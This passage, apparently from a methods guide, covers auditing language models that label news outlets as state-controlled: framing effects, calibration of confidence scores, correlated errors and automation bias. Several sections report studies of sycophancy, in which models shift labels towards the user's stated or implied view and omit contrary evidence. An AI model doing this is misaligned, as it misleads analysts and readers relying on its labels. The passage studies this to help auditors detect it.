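| A loaded category name | "Adversary-aligned" in place of "state-controlled" | The outlet serves an enemy |
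| A vague definition | "Flag outlets under state influence" | The model and the analyst mean the same thing by "influence" |
| A forced choice | "Answer only yes or no" | The available evidence settles the matter |
| One-sided examples | Three Chinese outlets, all labelled "propaganda" | Chinese outlets belong in the category |
| An assigned role | "You are a counter-intelligence officer" | There is a threat to find |
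| Earlier turns | Several messages about a suspected Russian campaign | The next outlet is part of it |

In *FramingQA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) measured how naming a possible answer in a question affects models' accuracy. They gave nine open models legal, financial and medical cases and asked them to choose among four categories. In one case, a customer wanted to know how to sue a national chain, which legal experts had classed as a question about courts. When asked neutrally which category fitted, the models were right 55 to 62 percent of the time. Naming the correct category ("Is this a courts question?") raised accuracy to between 67 and 90 percent, while naming a wrong one ("Is this a consumer question?") left it between 28 and 61 percent. The smallest Mistral model was right 88 percent of the time when the question named the correct category and 28 percent when it named a wrong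 one. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy fell only from 67 to 61 percent.

A yes-or-no question has to name a category, so an analyst who asks "Is this outlet state-controlled?" has already suggested an answer, even without meaning to. Kim and colleagues wrote more than 50 yes-or-no questions about each case, varying the category, the phrasing and the supporting premise. No model answered every version correctly for even one case, though that is a very strict standard and the models had to answer without reasoning first.

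### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to move its answer towards what the user seems to believe or want, when the user offers no new evidence. It probably comes in part from training on human preferences, since people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Kim and colleagues distinguish it from a framing effect, in which the model reasons from a false assumption in the question without social pressure to agree. An analyst who sees only the label usually can't tell which happened.

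Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured sycophancy by asking the same question twice, once with a remark that favoured "yes" and once with a remark that favoured "no". Their score, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, is:

S = log₁₀ (share of "yes" answers when pushed towards yes ÷ share of "yes" answers when pushed towards no)

A score of 0 means the user's remarks made no difference, and 0.3 means the model said "yes" twice as often when pushed towards it. On 500 contested questions from debate websites, Meta's Llama 4 Scout averaged 0.64 and Google's Gemma 3 4B averaged 0.66, so both said "yes" more than four times as often. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged −0.06, so it leaned slightly against the user. Across the six models tested, the effect generally grew as the user sounded more certain.

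Newer models sometimes agree less when a user openly asks for agreement, but more when the user simply states a decision. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about everyday decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Adding "right?" to the user's choice made many recent models less likely to agree. But when the user said "I've settled on Luna" and then asked whether it was the better choice, agreement rose by an average of 24 percentage points, and in 105 of the 106 models. These questions of taste and personal circumstance had no correct answer, so the figures can't be applied to media ownership. They suggest, though, that an analyst who tests a labeller with one kind of leading question could miss its response to another.

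Models seem to be somewhat less sycophantic about questions of fact. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model was given opposite opinions in separate conversations. It agreed with both sides on cats versus dogs at least 95 percent of the time, but on the shape of the earth it always agreed with one side and never with the other. Whether a government appoints an outlet's board is a question of fact, while "adversary-aligned" leaves more room for opinion, so sycophancy would probably affect the second label more. Even factual labels may be vulnerable when the outlet is obscure, because the model has little information about it.

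A model can respond to who the user is as well as to what the user says. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on news items about American policy disputes, with or without a description of the user's political group and a statement of the user's opinion. A panel of three models, two of them among the 13, scored each answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The group description alone moved all 13 models towards the position expected of such a user. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, moved most in response to the description but moved away from opinions that users stated outright. A test that used only stated opinions would therefore have made it look resistant to flattery. The exact scores are somewhat uncertain because the judging models' scores correlated only moderately (0.63) with human ratings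 of 100 answers.

Stated opinions also made the answers more one-sided. The share of answers that treated one position as the only defensible one rose from 18 to 38 percent, and the share that left out one side's facts rose from 9 to 28 percent. If the same happens in labelling, an analyst who reveals a suspicion could receive the expected label with a justification that omits the contrary evidence.

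Fu and colleagues also gave five of the models a political role. The role accounted for between 11 and 25 percent of the variation in the answers' political position, but for almost none of the variation in how far a user could then shift those answers. A counter-intelligence role might work similarly, changing the model's starting point without making it less open to a leading question. None of these studies tested that role, though the partisan identities Yang and Menczer assigned to models did change their ratings of news sites.

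*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites research in which sustained argument over several turns produced two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a small set of model components that carry a user's opinion to the answer, however the user phrases it. Disabling these components greatly reduced sycophancy and left accuracy mostly intact. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", without stating a view, a different set suppressed the model's original correct answer. An analyst who questions every "independent" label but accepts every "state-controlled" one could therefore lead the model to mislabel independent outlets as state-controlled.

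### Changes that favour neither side

Models also change their answers when a prompt is reworded in a way that favours neither side. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), rearranging the clauses of a prompt for a business-research task changed the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. Replacing words with synonyms changed them by about 3 points, which was not statistically significant.

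Wording has sometimes had less effect on political tasks. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) reports that small models occasionally changed their position on a motion when the researchers reworded the prompt, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini rarely did. But a stable label can still be wrong. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o mini rated political claims on a six-level scale of truthfulness, it gave much the same wrong answers whatever the wording. A model that has learned an outdated fact about Voice of America could likewise repeat it in response to every prompt.

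Some labels change even when the wording stays the same. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, reran identical prompts on Claude Sonnet 5, and 8 percent of 182 labels changed. For news reports about assassinations, 12.2 percent changed on a rerun and 12.1 percent after a paraphrase. The paraphrase therefore had no measurable effect on those reports, but an auditor who hadn't rerun the original prompt would have attributed the whole 12 percent to the wording.

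Sycophancy differs from this sort of instability because it has a direction. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) wrote eight versions of each prompt and calculated the share of pairs that produced different answers. If a model sides with the user in two versions and against the user in six, 12 of the 28 pairs differ, a score of 0.43. The score would be the same if the model sided with the user in six versions and against in two. The researchers therefore also compared individual versions with the neutral one, and found that requests for reassurance and signs of distress often increased agreement with the user.

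The choice of neutral prompt also matters. When Parikh compared "Luna is the better choice, right?" with "Is Luna the better choice?", the tag "right?" lowered agreement by an average of 7 points. It lowered agreement by 1 point when the prompts listed both names and by 17 when the question was whether to "go with Luna". With only one neutral prompt, the same leading question could therefore seem to have a small effect or a large one, depending on the prompt.

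### Following the definition or the name

Political scientists who classify texts by hand usually write a codebook, which defines each category and explains how to treat borderline cases. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) tested whether small open models follow a codebook, using existing ones for protests in the United States, political violence in Pakistan and party manifestos.

In one test on the Pakistani codebook, Halterman and Keith replaced informative category names such as "riot" with placeholders such as "LABEL_1". In another, they kept the names but attached each to a different definition. Neither change should have hurt a model that relied on the definitions, but the two models tested did worse in both tests. They also added a rule that a category did not apply to any document that discussed an elephant, and inserted a sentence about elephants into the documents. To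 pass, a model had to drop the category only when both the rule and the elephant were present, and the models did poorly.

After the researchers removed the clarifications and examples from the codebook, Mistral-7B scored higher with only the category names than with the names and definitions. It also labelled a manifesto sentence about education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook excluded education from that category. A labeller that failed to follow an exclusion in the same way might flag the BBC as state-controlled because it receives public money, even if the prompt excluded public broadcasters that make their own editorial decisions.

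*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) repeated the swapping test on 1,000 documents from each of the same three collections. For the protest reports, Mistral-7B followed the new definitions 11 percent of the time and kept to the category's usual name 56 percent of the time. The problem persisted in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, which never followed the new definition on a sample of 200 manifesto sentences and gave the original label for half of them. Additional training on human-labelled texts improved ordinary accuracy, but mostly made the models more likely to keep to the original names.

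These tests probably exaggerate the problem for everyday use. A human coder who read a definition of a march under the heading "rally" might reasonably suspect a typing error and ignore it. The models tested are also old or fairly small.

Mamaev and colleagues ran a more realistic test with three models from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5. They took 25 definitions of six contested concepts from published research and compared switching definitions with paraphrasing one. For protests, switching changed 40 to 47 percent of the labels, while paraphrasing changed 6 to 12 percent. One report described nurses picketing a hospital at the start of a strike. All three models labeled it a protest under a 2021 definition but not under the 2024 edition, which excludes strikes, and cited that exclusion.

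Current models can therefore apply a written rule, at least a concrete one, but not perfectly. Any attack that meets a strict definition of assassination, which requires the victim to die, also meets the looser definition that includes failed attempts. Yet the models rejected between 5 and 10 percent of such cases under the looser definition. Mamaev and colleagues also deliberately chose many borderline protest reports, so a definition would probably change fewer labels in an ordinary collection.

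Examples in a prompt can outweigh its definitions. When Mishra and colleagues gave every definition a new name but left the old names on the examples, Mistral-7B almost never followed the definitions (an F1 of at most 0.025). When they relabelled the same examples to match, its F1 rose to between 0.49 and 0.70. If an analyst narrows the definition of state control but keeps the old examples, the model may therefore continue to apply the old definition. One-sided examples are also risky, because the model could label outlets by the country the examples share instead of the rule the analyst intended.

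### A crossed experiment with invented numbers

An auditor can separate the effect of the question from that of the category name by testing every combination of the two. Suppose the test uses 200 outlets from countries that the analyst's government treats as adversaries. The reference list classifies 120 of them as controlled by their own governments and 80 as independent. Every prompt defines the category as outlets whose government decides what they publish. In the neutral version, the analyst asks whether the outlet meets this definition. The accusatory version begins, "We are exposing outlets that spread propaganda for hostile governments." Half of the prompts use the category name "state-controlled" and the other half use "adversary-aligned". Since the definition and the outlets stay the same, the wording should not change which outlets the model puts in the category.

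The auditor should ask about each outlet in a separate conversation. Mamaev and colleagues sent Claude Sonnet 5 short political claims in batches of up to 50, and it often gave a whole batch the same label. When they resubmitted one batch, all 50 labels changed.

The counts below are invented. Each row compares a prompt with the neutral "state-controlled" prompt, and one row shows a harmless paraphrase of the neutral prompt.

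| Prompt | Outlets flagged | Flags added | Flags dropped | Labels flipped | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, "state-controlled" | 110 | – | – | – | 7.5% |
| The same, paraphrased | 110 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 8.75% |
| Neutral, "adversary-aligned" | 118 | 13 | 5 | 9% | 13.75% |
| Accusatory, "state-controlled" | 126 | 19 | 3 | 11% | 20% |
| Accusatory, "adversary-aligned" | 142 | 35 | 3 | 19% | 35% |

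The accusatory question added 19 flags and dropped 3, which raised the total from 110 to 126 and the number of independent outlets wrongly flagged from 6 to 16. If flips were equally likely in either direction, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand experiments. The paraphrase added as many flags as it dropped, so the total stayed at 110. The share of flipped labels, which is the number of added and dropped flags divided by 200, is nearly the same for both, at 11 percent for the accusatory question and 10 percent for the paraphrase.

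Testing the two changes both separately and together also shows whether they reinforce each other. The accusatory question alone added 16 flags to the total and the loaded name alone added 8, so together they might be expected to add 24, but they added 32. An auditor who only tested each change separately would have missed the extra 8 flags.

Random flips roughly cancel in this example because the numbers of flagged and unflagged outlets are similar, but they can change the total when those numbers differ. Suppose a labeller flags 925 of 10,000 outlets. If 2 percent of all labels flipped at random, about 19 outlets would lose their flags and about 182 would gain one, raising the total to roughly 1,088. The auditor should therefore compare the accusatory prompt with reruns and paraphrases on the same list, rather than assume that random flips cancel.

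### Definitions and foregone conclusions

An analyst could object that a prompt ought to reflect the analyst's views. Someone who studies foreign influence has good reasons for defining the category in a particular way, and a model given no definition will use its own. Results from Mamaev and colleagues support this objection. Across the five definitions of protest they tested, the share of reports counted as protests ranged from 5.5 to 72 percent. A figure produced without a definition would have been neither neutral nor possible to interpret.

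Changing the definition can also legitimately flip labels mostly in one direction. When Google's Gemma 4 received the stricter 2024 definition of a protest, it changed 264 labels from "include" to "exclude", as expected, and only 10 the other way. One-way flips are therefore evidence of bias only if the definition stayed the same.

The defence fails when the prompt supplies the verdict along with the rule. An analyst can tell the two apart by asking whether a sentence would still be accurate if the outlet turned out to be independent. "State-controlled means that a government appoints the editors or can block a story" would be, because it can be used to assess the BBC as well as RT, but "This outlet launders Kremlin narratives" would not. The prompt can also include evidence that passes this test, such as corporate filings that name Qatar's emir as Al Jazeera's owner, provided that it doesn't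 leave out evidence on the other side.

A very broad definition passes this test but can still mislead. If the category covers any outlet whose reporting benefits an adversary, it will include newspapers that accurately report an American policy failure. An analyst may count such outlets, but should not publish the total under the name "state-controlled". Readers can check for this only if they can see the definition, which is often unpublished. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) notes that most of the political science studies it set out to replicate had no published codebook.

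### How well the remedies work

Written criteria help, but they need testing. Mamaev and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which using a fuller codebook instead of category names alone raised the average F1 across categories from 0.457 to 0.633. Forum AI's expert-guided judge also relied on detailed written standards. To check that a labeller is using the criteria, an auditor can replace "state-controlled" with "Category A" and run the same outlets again. If many labels change, the name was affecting them.

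Breaking the question into steps is less dependable. In tests by Stähelin and colleagues, untrained models did worse in seven of eight comparisons when they had to name a specific propaganda technique before choosing a broad category. They found that an early mistake, such as reading a news report about Nazis as propaganda, tended to determine the final answer. Asking separately about ownership, appointments and interference may still work well for judging state control, since those questions have factual answers, but the auditor should confirm that it does against the reference list.

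An "insufficient evidence" option gives the model an alternative to guessing and reveals uncertainty that a yes-or-no format hides. Under one definition of protest, Gemma 4 labeled 9 percent of the reports as protests and 63 percent as having insufficient evidence. An analyst would publish a protest rate of 9 percent by treating the undecided reports as negative, or 72 percent by treating them as positive. The option therefore works only if the analyst reports the undecided cases separately. Models can also overuse it. Claude Sonnet 5 chose it for nearly every political claim under two of the definitions of fake news.

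Testing several neutral paraphrases of a prompt shows how much the result depends on wording, and a majority vote across them can remove some of the noise. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of how choices like prompt wording affect research conclusions, used at least five wordings for each task. Paraphrasing can't remove an error that every wording shares. Five prompts that all call the category "adversary-aligned" would produce similar labels, which could all be biased in the same way.

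Hiding the hypothesis addresses the cause more directly. The analyst leaves out the purpose of the project, the suspected country and any earlier discussion, and gives the category a plain name. This is safer than including these details and telling the model to ignore them. Huang and colleagues found that instructions to judge independently tended to reduce sycophancy, but when Bhalla and Gligorić told models not to be sycophantic, some became less sycophantic and others more so. The instruction also helped least when the user sounded most certain.

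If the analyst can't remove the hint, they can ask the model to consider the opposite one. Bhalla and Gligorić asked models to work out what they would answer if the user had assumed the opposite, then give a final answer. For users who sounded certain, this cut Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02. Claude Haiku 4.5, which already leaned against users, leaned further against them. Part of the improvement may have come from letting the models reason, because these prompts gave ten worked examples and asked for a five-step answer, while the simple instruction allowed only one word.

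A labeller that searches the web also needs neutral search terms. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), slanted prompts changed about half of the documents a fact-checking system retrieved, but moved its verdicts by no more than 4 percentage points. But a person who checked those verdicts against the retrieved documents would be reading a selection that the slanted prompt had shaped.

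## Whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy

A model can return a confidence score with each label. Analysts can use these scores to decide which labels to accept without checking, or publish them to indicate how reliable a finding is. Both uses depend on calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A model is well calibrated if about 90 percent of the labels it gives with 90 percent confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level.

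### Three kinds of confidence score

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage along with the label. This works with any chatbot, but the model generates the percentage as text, like the rest of the answer, and it may not match how often such labels are correct.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculate a probability for each possible next token. If the answer must be "controlled" or "independent", the probability of the label's tokens measures how strongly the model favoured that label over the other. Analysts often can't get this number from closed models. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) reports that OpenAI returns probabilities for at most five candidates per token for GPT-6 Luna, and none when the model reasons before answering. Anthropic returns no token probabilities. Analysts can calculate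 them in full for open-weight models they run themselves.

The third method is to run the same prompt several times and count how often the answers agree. If eight runs out of ten return "controlled", the score is 80 percent. This works with closed models but multiplies the cost. It measures only how stable the answer is, and a stable answer can still be wrong.

Different confidence scores for the same model can vary greatly in calibration. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had eight models rate texts on qualities such as politeness and formality. For seven of the eight, agreement across runs was worse calibrated than stated confidence. On the four open models, the average probability of the answer's tokens was the best calibrated score. Calibration was far worse when the researchers asked those models whether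 their own answers were true and used the probability of the token "True" as the score. An auditor should therefore test the same kind of score the analyst will use.

### Expected calibration error

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, an auditor groups labels by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

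ECE = sum over groups of (labels in group ÷ all labels) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a labeller gives 200 labels at 90 percent confidence and 100 at 60 percent.

| Confidence | Labels | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 15 points |
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 55% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by group size, is (200 ÷ 300 × 15) + (100 ÷ 300 × 5), or about 11.7 percentage points. Studies usually write this as 0.117. An analyst who trusted the model's confidence scores would expect 240 of the 300 labels to be correct, but only 205 are.

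A labeller can have a low ECE and still be seriously overconfident about some outlets. Suppose another labeller gives 200 labels at 90 percent confidence and gets 180 right, so its ECE is zero. It is right about 148 of 150 famous outlets (99 percent) but only 32 of 50 obscure ones (64 percent). Its confidence is 26 points too high for the obscure outlets and too low for the famous ones, and these errors cancel out when ECE is calculated over all 200 labels.

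*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in commercial models, which were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. A model that knows less about Hungary than about Russia could likewise be more overconfident about Hungarian outlets. An auditor should therefore measure calibration separately for each group of countries, and for famous and obscure outlets. Each group needs enough outlets, because an accuracy of 64 percent measured on only 50 has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

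A labeller can also have a low ECE and be useless. If one web page in 500 comes from a controlled outlet, a model that gives every page a 0.2 percent chance of being controlled is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help anyone find those pages. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC matters most to an analyst deciding which labels to check, and calibration matters most to one who wants to treat the scores as probabilities.

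### Calibration in political and text-labelling tasks

Denney and DiGiuseppe ran a test that resembles labelling an outlet from its name. They gave models the names of 171 countries and asked them to reproduce 53 expert ratings of each country's democracy in 2023. GPT-6 Luna gave its answers an average probability of 91 percent, but only 52 percent matched the experts' ratings, with an ECE of 0.39. Jev, the fixed-option model, matched 54 percent with an ECE of 0.06, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B matched 51 percent with an ECE of 0.15. The three models were about equally accurate, so Luna's poor calibration could not be inferred from its accuracy.

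Luna's mistakes were often small, since 91 percent of its ratings were within one level of the experts'. A two-way label of "controlled" or "independent" does not allow for small mistakes. Luna's AUROC was only 0.61, so its confidence scores would not have helped much in choosing which ratings to check.

*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 19 language models on 18 labelling tasks. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of three of those models on the tasks most relevant here, along with the median for the study's 15 main tasks.

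| Task | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning of news articles | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Misinformation in news headlines | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Stance in tweets | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Median of main tasks | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

On the stance task, Opus 5 and Luna classified 67 and 66 percent of the tweets correctly, but Luna's expected calibration error (ECE) was nearly twice Opus 5's. Sonnet 5's low median ECE depends partly on how its answers were grouped. Its stated percentages clustered on a few round numbers, and its median ECE rose to 0.16 when Ibrahim and Zaki used groups of equal size.

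Opus 5 had the best median expected calibration error (ECE) of the 19 models, but its ECE was 0.51 when it rated empathy in messages between people seeking and offering support, and only 39 percent of its ratings were right. On the same task, Jev gave at least 90 percent confidence to its ratings of 78 percent of the messages, and 38 percent of those ratings were right. Good calibration on one task is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on another.

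*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

None of these studies tested whether models' confidence is reliable when they label state-controlled media. Ibrahim and Zaki gave the models a text to judge, while a labeller that has only an outlet's name must rely on memory. Denney and DiGiuseppe did test memory, but far more has been written about most countries' politics than about a provincial newspaper's owner, so overconfidence could be worse for obscure outlets. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) notes that calibration also varies with the prompt. These results justify testing a labeller's calibration, but an analyst can't use them to correct its confidence scores.

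### Refusals and "don't know" answers

An analyst can accept only labels above a chosen confidence threshold and leave the other outlets unlabelled. Raising the threshold usually improves accuracy but lowers coverage, the share of items that receive a label. The same threshold can have very different effects on different models. The following figures are medians across Ibrahim and Zaki's main tasks for labels with at least 90 percent confidence.

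| Model | Coverage | Accuracy of those labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 94% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26% | 86% |
| Jev | 38% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 86% | 64% |

An analyst can keep the labels a model is confident in and have a person or a better model label the rest. Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's labels when its confidence was above 80 percent and sent the other items to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Median accuracy was 67.4 percent, compared with 67.8 percent for Gemini alone, and the combination cost 56 percent as much.

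Models don't reliably abstain when they can't determine the answer. Denney and DiGiuseppe asked models to classify terrorist attacks, including 4,328 that human coders had marked "Unknown". GPT-6 Luna answered "Unknown" for only 3 percent of these, even when the prompt defined the term. Yet Claude Sonnet 5 overused a similar option when Mamaev and colleagues asked it about political claims. An auditor should test the labeller on some outlets whose control can't be determined from the evidence and check how often it abstains.

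Refusals can also distort a calibration score. Ibrahim and Zaki found that DeepSeek V3.2 gave a negative number as its confidence for 55 percent of the items in their study. They treated these as refusals to estimate and left them out, so the model's ECE covers fewer than half of its answers.

The outlets left unlabelled are unlikely to be a random selection, and leaving them out can distort an estimate. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5-nano to label sentences from US Federal Reserve minutes as favouring tighter or looser monetary policy, then estimated how the Fed's stance changed with consumer prices. The estimated effect was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with all of the model's labels. Keeping only labels above 90 percent confidence reduced it to 0.026, further from the human result. This is one case based on 37 documents, but an analyst of state media could make the same mistake. If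 the confident labels mostly belonged to famous broadcasters, the analyst could infer little about the rest of the list from the share of controlled outlets among them.

### A threshold that stops working

A confidence threshold that works on a test sample can fail on a collection with a different base rate of controlled outlets. Suppose a model labels 60 percent of controlled outlets and 1 percent of independent ones "controlled" with at least 90 percent confidence. The table applies these rates to three collections of 10,000 items.

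| Share controlled | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (test sample) | 3,000 | 50 | 98% |
| 5% | 300 | 95 | 76% |
| 0.2% | 12 | 100 | 11% |

The labeller and threshold are the same each time, and only the mix of controlled and independent items differs.

An analyst who knows both base rates can adjust a calibrated score. This requires odds, the probability that the outlet is controlled divided by the probability that it isn't:

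new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

If a model was calibrated on a sample in which half the outlets were state-controlled, the base-rate odds were 1 to 1, and a score of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1. In a collection where 5 percent of outlets are controlled, the base-rate odds are 1 to 19, so the same score means odds of 9 to 19, or a probability of 32 percent. A 90 percent probability in that collection would require an original score of 99.4 percent.

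The adjustment assumes that the labeller recognises each type of outlet as well as it did in the sample. A web crawl will probably include more obscure outlets than a curated list, so the adjusted score could still be too high.

### Recalibrating on a labelled sample

Analysts can often improve the confidence scores by using a sample of outlets that have reference labels. The simplest method, histogram binning, replaces each confidence level with the accuracy observed at that level. In the first ECE example, 90 percent would become 75 percent, with a margin of error of about 6 points, and 60 percent would become 55 percent, with a margin of about 10 points. An analyst who accepted only labels with at least 90 percent confidence would then accept none.

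Temperature scaling adjusts a model's scores using one number, the temperature *T*. The analyst converts each score to log-odds (the natural logarithm of its odds), divides by *T* and converts the result back to a probability. A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 50 percent. Ibrahim and Zaki fitted temperatures on three tasks and tested them on the other 15. The fitted temperature for GPT-5.6 Luna was about 6, which turns 90 percent into 59 percent, and the model's median ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.13. Meta's Llama 4 Scout improved from 0.31 to 0.06, while Claude Opus 5 got slightly worse, from 0.07 to 0.09.

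Temperature scaling can't move a score from above 50 percent to below it, so it can't correct the scores for a group of outlets about which the model is confident but usually wrong. Histogram binning can, but only if the analyst recalibrates that group separately. In the example with famous and obscure outlets, the model is right 90 percent of the time overall, so recalibrating the two groups together would change nothing.

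Wang and colleagues warn that some methods improve ECE by giving nearly every label the same score. Platt scaling, which fits a curve to the labelled sample, often cut ECE from above 0.40 to below 0.03, but it moved most scores close to the model's overall accuracy. Such scores are right on average but barely help a checker find the mistakes. Wang and colleagues prefer temperature scaling because it keeps more of the differences between scores.

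Their results don't clearly support that preference. They also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Platt scaling reached 0.17 on the token probabilities of DeepSeek-R1-7B, and temperature scaling reached 0.22. The original scores may have contained little information about which answers were wrong, and no recalibration method can add that information.

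### When several models agree

An analyst might instead ask several models about the same outlet and trust a label when they all agree. This would work well if the models made unrelated mistakes. Three models that are each right 90 percent of the time would all be wrong about only one outlet in 1,000, and their unanimous labels would be 99.9 percent accurate. But if they were all wrong about the same outlets, they would always agree and still be right only 90 percent of the time.

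Language models share many mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. Weaker models in the vote probably account for part of that gap. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote gave no reliable way to tell which one.

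The 87 percent figure doesn't transfer directly to a two-way label, because with only two options, two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. For state-media labels, the important question is whether models are wrong about the same outlets. They could be, if they learned about an outlet from the same few web pages. The news-site ratings that Yang and Menczer collected from language models agreed much more closely with one another than with the experts' ratings.

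Using models from different companies, or more accurate ones, doesn't solve the problem. In a small, exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models from OpenAI and Anthropic were all wrong on the same 6 of 46 science questions, and were often confident in the wrong answers they shared. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

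Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. If two models give an outlet different labels under the same definition, at least one must be wrong, so the analyst knows to check that outlet. Agreement is better evidence when the models relied on different sources, for example if one used ownership records and another used documented interference in the newsroom.

### Probability terms in US intelligence reports

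US intelligence analysts report probability separately from confidence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, set the rules in *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive gives two sets of terms for probability and strongly encourages analysts not to mix the two sets.

| Probability | Terms |
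|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance, or remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely, or highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely, or improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely, or probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely, or highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain, or nearly certain |

In January 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency began an experiment that put percentages on the judgements in two of its main product lines, according to *ICs Struggle to Express*.

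In the Directive, confidence describes the basis for a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the source material and how well the analyst understands the subject. An analyst may not put a confidence level such as "high confidence" in the same sentence as a probability term.

A model's confidence score corresponds to probability in the Directive's system, which treats probability and confidence separately. A score of 60 percent could mean that the evidence was strong but conflicting, as it might be for Anadolu, or that the model had almost no information about the outlet. An analyst using the Directive's system could make the difference clear by writing: "A government probably controls this outlet. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on a model's memory and one press report."

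The analyst should choose the probability term after testing the model's calibration. In the first ECE example, a score of 90 percent would translate to "very likely", but labels with that score were right only 75 percent of the time, so the correct term is "likely".

The Directive's confidence levels are less precise than its probability terms. The National Intelligence University notes that the Directive did not define them, so analysts and agencies have used them inconsistently. A research team adding confidence levels to its state-media labels would have to define them itself. For example, it could reserve "high confidence" for outlets where it has found both ownership records and documented evidence of who makes editorial decisions.

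## How analysts respond to a model's label

Many teams have a person check a model's labels before publishing them, but seeing the label first can make that person less likely to notice a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of this effect, called automation bias, in AI-assisted work, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

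### How a label changes a reviewer's judgement

People who see a suggested answer tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. A reviewer who sees "state-controlled" beside a Nigerian newspaper's name may look for evidence against the label and keep it if they find none. Without the label, the same reviewer would have needed evidence of state control before describing the newspaper that way.

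Reviewers may also stop searching too early. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment in which people researched consumer products with either an AI search tool or an ordinary search engine. Those using the AI tool tended to accept its first answer, even on hard tasks where accuracy was low. This habit would be risky with an outlet like Anadolu, whose official documents make it look independent.

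*Efficiency with Rigor! A Trustworthy LLM-powered Workflow for Qualitative Data Analysis* (2025) reports that most analysts judged a model's output by whether it seemed meaningful, without examining its reasoning. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that a model changed people's answers to reasoning questions more often when it discussed them than when it only stated an answer. A reviewer who asks the model to defend a label may therefore be more likely to accept the label, even if it is wrong.

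People can also rely on a model's explanation instead of checking the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people recruited online to act as fact-checkers. For each of eight claims, participants saw an AI verdict and could open two evidence documents, then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Among those who got no written explanation, 83 percent opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the two groups that got one.

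Participants relied on the AI about equally often with and without explanations, so reading less evidence did not clearly lead to worse decisions. Overall, they relied on 73 percent of the AI's correct verdicts and 36 percent of its wrong ones. Everyone in the experiment could open the documents, so the results don't measure how much the evidence itself helped.

### Wrong flags and missed outlets

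*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they overlook a problem that the system did not flag. A reviewer makes the first kind by accepting a "state-controlled" label for an independent newspaper, and the second by not noticing that the labeller did not flag Press TV.

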